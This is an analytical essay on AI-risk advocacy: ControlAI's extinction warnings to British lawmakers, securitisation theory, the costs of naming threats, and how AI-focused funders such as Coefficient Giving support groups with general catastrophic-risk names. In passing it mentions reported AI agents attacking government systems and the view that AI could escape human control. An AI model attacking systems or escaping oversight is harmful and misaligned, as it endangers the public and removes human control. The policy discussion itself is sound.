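|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | About 46 | 16 months | About 35 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 | About 5.5 years | About 35 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the European Union | 87 | About 12 months | About 87 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate change law | 412 | 3.5 years | About 118 |

The Big Ask counted signatures on a parliamentary motion, which commit an MP to very little, and the People's Pledge had a sympathetic press and wide public support from the start. ControlAI began with an unfamiliar issue and no contacts in Parliament, so matching Zero Hour's pace is a considerable achievement. But these comparisons measure only how fast campaigns recruited politicians, so they can't show whether a candid message helped.

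### What would show that candour works?

Evidence from outside the campaign shows that campaigners have affected what some lawmakers say in public. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026) records that Lord Hunt asked the government about an international moratorium on superintelligent AI and thanked ControlAI for its support. Three weeks earlier, a peer had warned the House of Lords of "risks—including extinction", according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026). Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 10th December 2025* (2025) records that an MP who opened a debate on AI thanked another campaign group, PauseAI, for helping to prepare it.

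They have had much less success in changing the law. The government told journalists that Sobel's bill was the wrong approach, and Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual members very rarely pass without government support. At the Labour Party conference, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, partly through copyright law, and refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quotes a lawyer who thought this overstated the law. Ministers also hear far more from the AI industry and its supporters than from ControlAI. lgonza found that ministers had at least 530 meetings with the former from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

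Events also make it harder to judge the campaign's effect. Breese attributes the growing pressure for a law to an Anthropic researcher's resignation over safety and to reports of AI agents attacking government systems in Australia, the United States and Canada. These may explain much of the attention since the summer, but they cannot explain the 125 signatures, which ControlAI had collected by early May. By November Parliament was due to hold what Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, describes as the first debate on the subject in the Commons chamber. Lake is one of ControlAI's signatories, but by then the news had given MPs other reasons to want a debate.

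Other lawmakers have asked for binding AI rules for reasons that don't depend on extinction risk. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI safety law and an oversight body covering the whole supply chain.

An experiment would help separate the effect of the message from the effect of the effort behind it. ControlAI could take 200 lawmakers it has not met and brief a randomly chosen half about extinction from AI. The same staff would brief the other half about AI systems that hack hospitals and power grids, and both briefings would end with the same request. A result of 48 signatures against 35 could still be chance, so the researchers would need a larger difference or lawmakers from several parliaments.

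Researchers should also track whether politicians take political risks or make sacrifices for the issue, such as voting against the party leadership or giving up another priority to make room for an AI bill. Someone unconnected with the campaign should interview lawmakers who refused to sign, to find out whether the warning put them off. A briefing that persuades half its audience and makes the other half dismissive may be a poor choice if the dismissive half includes the ministers.

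### How a danger becomes an emergency

The fourth argument is that naming a threat allows governments to do things they would otherwise refuse to do. The international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and their colleagues developed securitisation theory in the 1990s to explain why some problems become matters of security while others, perhaps just as dangerous, do not. In their account, someone with authority, such as a prime minister, declares that a danger threatens the survival of something people value. Leaders can then take extraordinary measures, such as rationing or emergency detention, but only if the relevant audience accepts the claim. E-International Relations' *A Well-Intentioned Curse?* quotes their 1998 definition, in which securitisation "takes politics beyond the established rules of the game".

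This is hard to do for an unnamed threat, because the audience has to believe that something specific endangers it. ControlAI's campaign follows the theory quite closely. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign in Parliament, wants the government to formally recognise superintelligent AI as a national and global security threat. Andrea hopes that enough countries will take superintelligent AI at least as seriously as nuclear war, and will then use inspections and sanctions to prevent its development.

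The Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears studied whether this can work for threats to all of humanity. In *Existential security*, Sears (2020) proposed a security policy aimed at the survival of humanity, whereas national security aims at the survival of one state. In his doctoral thesis, he then examined why the great powers had accepted some dangers as existential but not others. According to Belfield's (2023) posthumous tribute, *Nathan Sears*, they had accepted nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter as existential threats requiring extraordinary action. They had not reached the same agreement on international control of atomic energy, a ban on nuclear weapons, climate change, biodiversity loss or AI.

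Nobody has the authority to declare an emergency for humanity as a prime minister can for a nation, so a claim made on humanity's behalf needs the great powers to agree. Sears thought "great powers" should mean the states able to destroy humanity, which he identified as the United States, Russia and China. The governments that must accept the warning therefore include those with the most to give up. His cases fit this explanation fairly well. Preventing proliferation keeps nuclear weapons away from other countries, whereas international control or a ban would have taken them from the great powers.

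Biological weapons fit less well, since the great powers agreed to give up their own. But Belfield doubts that the Biological Weapons Convention counts as a success, because the Soviet Union cheated. Uchaev and Kvartalnov are more pessimistic than Sears. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024), they conclude that no attempt to securitise nuclear weapons or climate change globally has succeeded.

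In *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) blames this failure on how rival powers think about nuclear weapons. Their strategists justify deterrence in terms of national security, which obscures the case for protecting humanity as a whole. Delay may make the problem worse. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) uses the atomic bomb to warn that states can adopt a dangerous technology and then become locked into it.

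A successful declaration is not always welcome either. Martin (2022), in *Climate Change and Global Security*, notes that scholars associate securitisation with stronger executive power, secrecy and the suspension of individual rights. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask whether Sears's idea would safeguard humanity or globalise power. An emergency law to stop superintelligence would need close surveillance of computing, and a government could keep that surveillance long after the emergency. Warnings of extinction did worst in both message tests described earlier, so any benefit from naming that threat probably comes through officials and lawmakers rather than through mobilising the public.

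### What naming can cost

For AI, the most worrying drawback of naming the threat is that a warning can speed up the race it was meant to stop. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The letter helped start the American programme, and Germany never came close to building a bomb.

Politicians have responded to warnings about AI in a similar way. When a journalist asked Vance, by then vice-president, whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he did not know. He worried that China would carry on and that Americans would end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. Soares took this as a good sign, because Vance was discussing the real problem. But the same reasoning could lead someone who believes AI is dangerous to build it faster. In Britain, the technology minister Liz Lloyd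 answered Lord Hunt's call for a moratorium by arguing that the country would be safest as a leader in developing and deploying AI (Hersey, 2026, *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*). Even Berger told Ahmed that success would include serious investment in British AI.

ControlAI's supporters can reply that governments were already racing for commercial reasons before anyone warned them. That is true, and a warning that superintelligence would escape everyone's control gives a government less reason to race than a warning that a rival will control it. But a campaigner cannot decide which warning a minister hears, and calling AI a national security threat makes the one about a rival easier to hear.

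Frank warnings can also provoke a backlash, because a government can accept that a danger exists and still resent the person or country that announces it. After Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on the dangers of AI, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026). He may have objected more to the confrontation than to the fear, since President Xi Jinping has said that AI needs to remain under human control.

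A campaigner who names a threat and gives a date also risks a reputation for false alarms. The researcher who resigned from Anthropic said AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Suppose the true chance of that is 10 per cent. There is then a 90 per cent chance that the decade will end without the disaster, and if it does, many people will conclude that the warning was foolish, although it was correct. The warning will look just as foolish if regulation prevents the disaster. Campaigners can reduce this problem by giving probabilities instead of deadlines, but a probability makes a weaker headline. Someone who warns of catastrophe in general can't be wrong about a date, but people may ignore the warning more easily because it doesn't give one.

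Naming a biological threat can also help an attacker. In 2011 Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone to cause it. Publishing a dangerous method is the obvious example, but he also noted that drawing attention to an idea can raise the risk even when the idea is already public. A would-be attacker may not know which of many possibilities are worth pursuing, and an alarmed expert who singles one out helps them choose.

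The risk of helping an attacker is a reason to limit detail, but it seldom requires complete silence about the threat. The public already knows that engineered pathogens are possible, and legislators can't fund defences against something they have never heard of. A health minister can tell parliament that DNA screening needs funding because somebody might build a dangerous virus, and leave specialists to discuss in private which virus that might be.

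## How do groups concerned with one threat work under a general name?

ControlAI tells lawmakers which threat it fears. Other people with the same worry belong to organisations named after global risk, long-term resilience or future generations. They may still form a cause-specific network, meaning funders, researchers and advocates who share a concern about one threat. Some sincerely think general measures work best, while others may find that a general name gets them more access. A group's grants, publications and authors sometimes show which is true of it, but its name does not.

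### How a concern about AI enters a general law

Suppose a foundation worries that companies will lose control of advanced AI, and a parliament is drafting a law on catastrophes in general. The foundation's first opportunity to influence the law is its list of example threats. An adviser can suggest adding AI, or a broader term that covers it, such as "emerging technologies".

The next opportunity is the consultation clause. The US Act of 2022 requires officials to consult experts on each threat it lists, so a few words naming a threat give its specialists a say in the work. In a small field, many of those specialists will have received grants from this foundation or a similar one.

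Officials may then commission a study, and the foundation can pay for part of it or support the researchers who write it. The foundation can also pay for a specialist to work for a year in a ministry or a legislator's office. Throughout, its funding determines which outside groups can afford to lobby for the law.

None of these stages requires anyone to lie, and each has an ordinary justification, since officials do need experts and most ministries have few people who understand AI. But the stages can reinforce one another. Listing a threat creates work for experts, who then write the study that justifies keeping it on the next list. No single case below includes every stage, but together the cases cover most of them.

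### The UN report on hazards that escalate

One concerned group, a Geneva think tank called the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, funded the literature review and expert survey behind the UN disaster office's 2023 report on hazards with escalation potential. Two of the report's seven authors worked at the institute and two at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The others came from the UN office, the International Science Council and University College London.

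UNDRR, the UN disaster office, already had a catalogue of 302 hazards. Specialists judged which of these could escalate into a global catastrophe, and the hazards were ranked by the share of yes answers. International armed conflict scored 100 per cent, with 26 answers for and none against. Flash floods scored 49 per cent, with 38 for and 39 against.

The ten hazards with the most agreement included pandemics, volcanic gases, nuclear winter, disrupted infrastructure and harmful algal blooms. AI could not have been among them because it was not in the catalogue. Respondents noted that AI and climate change were missing, and the authors added both as processes that can create or worsen other hazards. They wrote more about AI than about any of the ten, called it "a primary driver of existential risk", and suggested that the next update of the catalogue take the finding into account.

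A funder with one fixed concern does not seem to have shaped the survey results. The top ten included algal blooms, which few people in the catastrophic risk field worry about, but not asteroids, which were in the catalogue. The emphasis on AI more likely came from the literature review, because it covered publications that explicitly mention global catastrophic or existential risk, and many of those are about AI. The paper does not give the number of respondents who raised AI, so it is hard to know how much weight the survey gave it.

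Most of their conclusions apply to many hazards. They describe ten characteristics that the worst hazards tend to share and match each with a weakness in government, illustrated by a past disaster. Hazards that grow exponentially, for example, expose poor preparation, as Ebola did when it killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa between 2014 and 2016. Hazards that come from technology expose slow regulation, as when two laboratories made bird flu spread more easily between mammals in 2011. They recommend looking for "circuit-breaker" actions that stop a disaster from growing, whatever started it.

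The Simon Institute has since concentrated on the international governance of AI. A government that followed the UN report's advice would mostly be preparing for things other than AI, though someone who knew only the institute's present work might suspect that the report was about AI all along.

### What a funder's categories reveal

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, has long put its AI and biosecurity grants under the general heading of global catastrophic risks. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) added up the grants in the funder's online database on 1 December 2021 and found more than $196 million for risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $37 million for global catastrophic risks in general. AI received about 59 per cent of the total and general work about 11 per cent, although Cremer and Kemp note that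 not all the AI grants concerned existential risk.

The sums have grown a great deal. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025, including grants for global health and animal welfare. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that it was on track for $2 billion in 2026. In November 2025 it gave $36 million to a single AI safety organisation, Redwood Research, almost as much as Cremer and Kemp had counted for all general work four years earlier.

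General work also has a larger budget now, at least on paper. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* describes a fund that has made more than 250 grants worth over $400 million. The AI fund has made more than 480 grants, according to a Longterm Wiki copy of its page from March 2026. The general fund is for work outside the dedicated AI and biosecurity funds, but Coefficient Giving also states that "we primarily focus on these two areas". Some of the general fund's money goes to strengthening the effective altruism movement. Open Philanthropy explains that the staff who handle capacity building, which means recruiting and training people for the field, used to be called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)". The $400 million is therefore a poor measure of spending on hazards in general, and comparing it directly with the $37 million of 2021 would be misleading.

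Individual grants show that the categories only loosely describe the work. Open Philanthropy's *Global Shield Global Catastrophic Risks Advocacy* and *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience* each describe a grant to a group with a general name. Longterm Wiki's *Good Ancestors Policy*, *ERA* and *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* reproduce the funder's texts for three other grants.

| Recipient | What the money was for | Amount | Funder's category |
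|---|---|---|---|
| Global Shield | Advocacy on global catastrophic risks, first in the US and Australia | $2.32 million over two years | AI and biosecurity |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | General support for a British think tank on extreme risks | £4 million over three years, plus up to £3 million in matching funds | AI and biosecurity |
| Good Ancestors | Advocacy on catastrophic risks in Australia | $580,236 over two years | AI |
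| ERA | Fellowships on risks from advanced AI, and a conference on AI governance | £1.88 million | Global catastrophic risks capacity building |
| Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator | Training engineers to work on AI alignment | £0.85 million | Global catastrophic risks capacity building |

The first three recipients describe their purpose in general terms, but the funder paid them because of particular threats. The last two teach people about AI with money from a general budget. Anyone who estimated spending on each hazard from the category names alone would get it wrong in both directions.

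A grant's category shows why the funder was interested, or simply which of its teams had the budget, but not what the recipient promised to do. General support normally lets a charity spend the money as it sees fit, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience works on how the British government manages risk as a whole, as well as on AI and biosecurity. Still, a charity that wants its grant renewed will notice which parts of its work the funder cares about, so funding can lead a general organisation to do more work on AI even if no contract mentions it.

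Cambridge students, with help from researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, also took the general approach when they set up an all-party group for future generations in the British Parliament. They named it after the people they hoped to protect, so a member could join out of concern for pensions or the climate without having a view on AI.

### What Global Shield did with the money

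Global Shield, the lobbying organisation Sepasspour co-founded, is the best test of whether a group with AI and biosecurity money does general work. It started with $550,000 from the catastrophic risk fund of the charity Founders Pledge and from six of the charity's members, who promise to give away part of their business earnings.

Founders Pledge's *Reducing global risks* reports that Global Shield held a summit in September 2024 where members of Congress met people from FEMA, RAND and other organisations to discuss how to carry out the 2022 Act. Global Shield also worked with Congress to require a new review of federal continuity plans, which set out how agencies would keep operating in an emergency.

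The review matters because it restores part of what the 2022 Act lost when Congress dropped the report on whether the government could keep working after a catastrophe. Continuity plans would help after a nuclear war, a pandemic or a severe solar storm, but would do very little to stop a company from losing control of an AI system. A funder that wanted only an AI policy under a different name would have had little reason to pay for this.

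This account has limits, since a charity describing its own grants will naturally choose successes, and other people also worked on the review. A mandate to examine plans also does not itself improve them. But the general label does match the work here, even though Open Philanthropy later funded it out of an interest in AI and biosecurity.

Founders Pledge, by contrast, concentrates its own general fund on tension between the great powers. The fund had raised $5.1 million and granted $2.1 million to 12 organisations and projects. One grant of $429,000 helped the US National Academy of Sciences set up a forum to coordinate unofficial talks between Americans, Russians and Chinese. In Sepasspour's terms, this is cross-cutting policy. Although the fund is organised around a common driver, it also supports work on individual threats, including a $300,000 project on AI competition to which it contributed.

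### AI work from a general risk programme

Scientists who had built the first atomic bombs founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists in November 1945. In 1946 they renamed it the Federation of American Scientists to broaden its focus. Its current Global Risk programme lists nuclear war, the next pandemic, biological attack and asteroid collision as key areas, but not AI.

The programme has nevertheless published a long study of AI, the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, paid for the study and helped organise the workshops it drew on. More than 300 people attended these workshops, which covered AI's effects on biosecurity, cyber security, nuclear risk and the armed forces.

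The authors fit AI into a general formula from national security:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

A threat is an actor with the intention and ability to do harm, a vulnerability is a weakness that allows the harm, and the consequence is the damage. One argument is that AI can increase all three at once. In a cyberattack, for instance, it can give a criminal skills that used to take years to learn. Hospitals that depend on complex software give the criminal more to attack, and a faster attack leaves less time to limit the damage. If people lose control of an AI system, the weakness in their oversight makes the system itself a threat, which fits the three categories less neatly.

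The study describes three views of AI: that it is mostly hype, that it is a powerful but normal technology, and that it may become autonomous and escape human control. It examines global risk mainly through the second and third views, because catastrophes are easier to see from there, and this affects its conclusions. The choice is reasonable in a study of catastrophic risk, but a sceptic could complain that it rules out the sceptical answer in advance.

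A shorter briefing, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, recommends policies meant to be sound under all three views. Most are specific to AI, such as testing systems in realistic conditions and restricting access to the most dangerous ones. The last is a general recommendation that governments invest in crisis response and spare capacity for when prevention fails.

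The focus on AI is open, with AI in both titles, and the long study names its funder and thanks the institute's staff as partners before the first chapter. The general programme's contacts give the work on AI access to nuclear and biological specialists, who might not have come to a meeting held by an AI campaign.

### Which label should recruiters use?

People in these networks have argued about names, mostly over how to attract new colleagues. Alexander (2022), in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, objected to introducing AI safety through longtermism because recruiters would first have to discuss whether people in the year 30,000 matter as much as people alive now. He thought it simpler to tell listeners that AI might kill them and everyone they know.

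Alexander, a psychiatrist and widely read blogger, also argued that the philosophy rarely changes what anyone should do. He estimated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an apocalypse is worth about 7,000 lives today, which the best charities could save for about $30 million. Someone who cares only about people alive now should therefore be willing to spend that much to reduce the risk by one in a million, and he expected the money to reduce it by much more.

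In a reply to Alexander's essay, the philosopher William MacAskill defended the name "longtermism" because it was closer to what he believed. He worried about people who joined a movement for its means instead of its goals. If AI progress slowed, recruits who had come only because they feared for their lives would leave. Others might decide that aligned AI could give them an immensely long and happy life, accept the risk, and try to build it faster.

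MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, also wrote publicly that he thought most people working on existential risk, himself included, attributed the large majority of it to AI. An alarming message about existential risk was therefore mainly a message about AI. This supports the suspicion that the broader term is used narrowly in practice.

MacAskill cited early message tests by Rethink Priorities in which longtermism did about as well as existential risk. None of those messages was specifically about AI, but when people said how much the government should prepare for each of about ten risks, AI came last. MacAskill did not think that result meant much. In the same organisation's British pilot two years later, AI safety came near the top and longtermism well below it, which suggests that choosing a permanent name based on a survey is risky.

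In 2023 the officer who led Open Philanthropy's grants for longtermist recruiting took a position close to Alexander's. Many people who had arrived through effective altruism were by then mainly worried about technologies they expected soon, and recruits could share that worry without the philosophy. The officer also worried that it was dishonest to introduce people to a broad movement while hoping and expecting that they would end up working on one or two problems. The main evidence against this position was that relatively few people working full time on AI or biosecurity had come in through existential risk alone.

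Others wanted to protect the broad movement from its specialists. *“Big tent” effective altruism is very important (particularly right now)* advises deliberately developing subfields without branding them as effective altruism. Outside the movement, Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* argues that reducing existential risk seems important even without longtermist philosophy.

### Groups that dropped the general name

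Several organisations have since chosen to name AI. The careers adviser 80,000 Hours, which had covered many global problems, announced in March 2025 that it would focus more on artificial general intelligence. The clearest case came in August 2026, when EA Funds, which makes grants from pooled donations, closed its Long-Term Future Fund and opened a Transformative AI Fund.

The old fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the new one will mainly support AI safety research and AI governance. For now it will fund biosecurity and nuclear work only where they overlap with AI, because its staff see fewer opportunities in those areas and have limited expertise in them.

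EA Funds decided to close the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) rather than keep its name and quietly change what it funded. The outgoing managers write in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that they thought this was the right course because donors had trusted them to spend the money in line with the purpose of the gifts. Giving What We Can, a charity that recommends funds to donors, also treats the old and new funds as different. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that the charity's evaluation of the old fund could not stand in for one of the new AI fund. The charity also removed the Emerging Challenges Fund, another general fund, because the organisation that ran it was closing it.

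Donors now know more precisely what their money will support, but someone with a small, early project on nuclear winter has one fewer place to apply. A general fund can move its money when a new danger appears, while the managers of an AI fund would first have to explain the shift or rename the fund again.

### Emphasis and concealment

Critics have accused these networks of hiding a narrow agenda behind general words. The accusation covers both emphasis and concealment, which deserve different judgements. Emphasis means leading with one true reason among several. For example, people who fear AI might tell a coastal town that a backup radio network will help in a flood, and the town would get a network that works in floods. Concealment means deliberately leaving someone with a false belief that matters to their decision, such as that a study was independent when an interested party had paid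 for it.

Crary (2023) observes that longtermists rank AI and engineered pathogens as the most probable existential risks. The grant figures support this, and Coefficient Giving says much the same on its website, so it is hard to call the preference a secret. However, an official invited to a meeting on global catastrophic risk may never look at a funder's website, and so may not know about the preference.

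The forum user blakestaceyMA posted an academic abstract containing a harsher accusation against effective altruism. According to the abstract, the public and new recruits heard about global poverty from the beginning, while the core community pursued AI safety and existential risk, an agenda "hidden in plain sight". A careful researcher could have found an agenda in plain sight, but a student who joined to fight malaria might still have felt misled. The Open Philanthropy officer's unease about recruiting suggests that the criticism had some basis. But the accusation concerns how a movement recruits, and does not show that anyone deceived a legislator about catastrophic risk.

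Cremer and Kemp, who worked at institutes in Oxford and Cambridge in the field they criticise, argue that abstract definitions often mask moral assumptions. They were more concerned with these assumptions than with hidden hazards. Their best example is Bostrom's account of existential risk, which covers any permanent failure to reach a very advanced level of technology. By that definition, if people lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress, it would be an existential catastrophe. Few politicians who promised to reduce existential risk would think they had promised to prevent such a future.

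The objection is strong against the definition but weaker against the policies. The UN report, for instance, defines existential risk as human extinction or the irreversible collapse of society worldwide, and does not mention reaching technological maturity. The US Act likewise deals with deaths, damage and the survival of government. Both official texts use the idea from philosophy without its contentious part. Values could still affect which hazards researchers study first, which is why Cremer and Kemp also want more varied researchers and more democratic ways of choosing policies.

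The accusation of concealment reached a wider audience in October 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was helping to fund AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, another organisation with a general name. Critics feared that the fellows would focus lawmakers on speculative disasters instead of present harms, and promote licensing rules that might favour the largest AI companies. Some of those companies had personal or financial ties to Open Philanthropy.

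Horizon and Open Philanthropy rejected the suggestion that the fellows were there to promote a funder's agenda. In their defence, the programme openly recruited specialists in AI and biotechnology, and scientific societies have paid for fellows in Congress since 1973. Legislators can also ignore a fellow's advice. But an office that gets free expertise on one subject will probably do more on that subject, even if the fellow is fair. The funder can therefore influence what Congress pays attention to without giving anyone instructions, which gives voters a reason to know who is paying.

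### What disclosure would settle it

The UN office and the Federation of American Scientists both named the funder, which is a good start, but readers can't learn from the name what the funder hoped to get. Coefficient Giving's grant pages help somewhat by listing a category for each grant, though an official who met Global Shield would have to know to look there.

Grant proposals and progress reports would be the most telling documents, because they record what a group tells its funders. Suppose a think tank tells a ministry that it wants a law covering every hazard equally, but tells its funder that the law is a way to bring in controls on AI. It has then misled the ministry, even if the controls are sensible. If it tells both that the law would cover all hazards and also help with AI, it has only chosen an emphasis. Funders seldom publish these papers in full, so outsiders usually cannot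 compare the two accounts. A parliamentary committee could ask for the papers when a group gives evidence, with personal details and anything useful to an attacker removed.

Groups with general names could also publish how they divide staff time and money between hazards, and which hazards they consider most dangerous. A group that spends four fifths of its budget on AI may have good reasons, but officials should know about that spending before treating the group's priorities as a neutral survey of the field. For fellows, a useful record would include who pays them, which bills they worked on, and whether the funder has investments that those bills could affect.

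An official can learn a good deal by asking an advocate whether the group would still support a measure if it did nothing about the threat the group fears most. Global Shield could answer yes for its continuity review, because the review would be worth doing even if AI did not exist. An advocate who answers no can still have a good proposal, but should argue for it as a measure against that threat.
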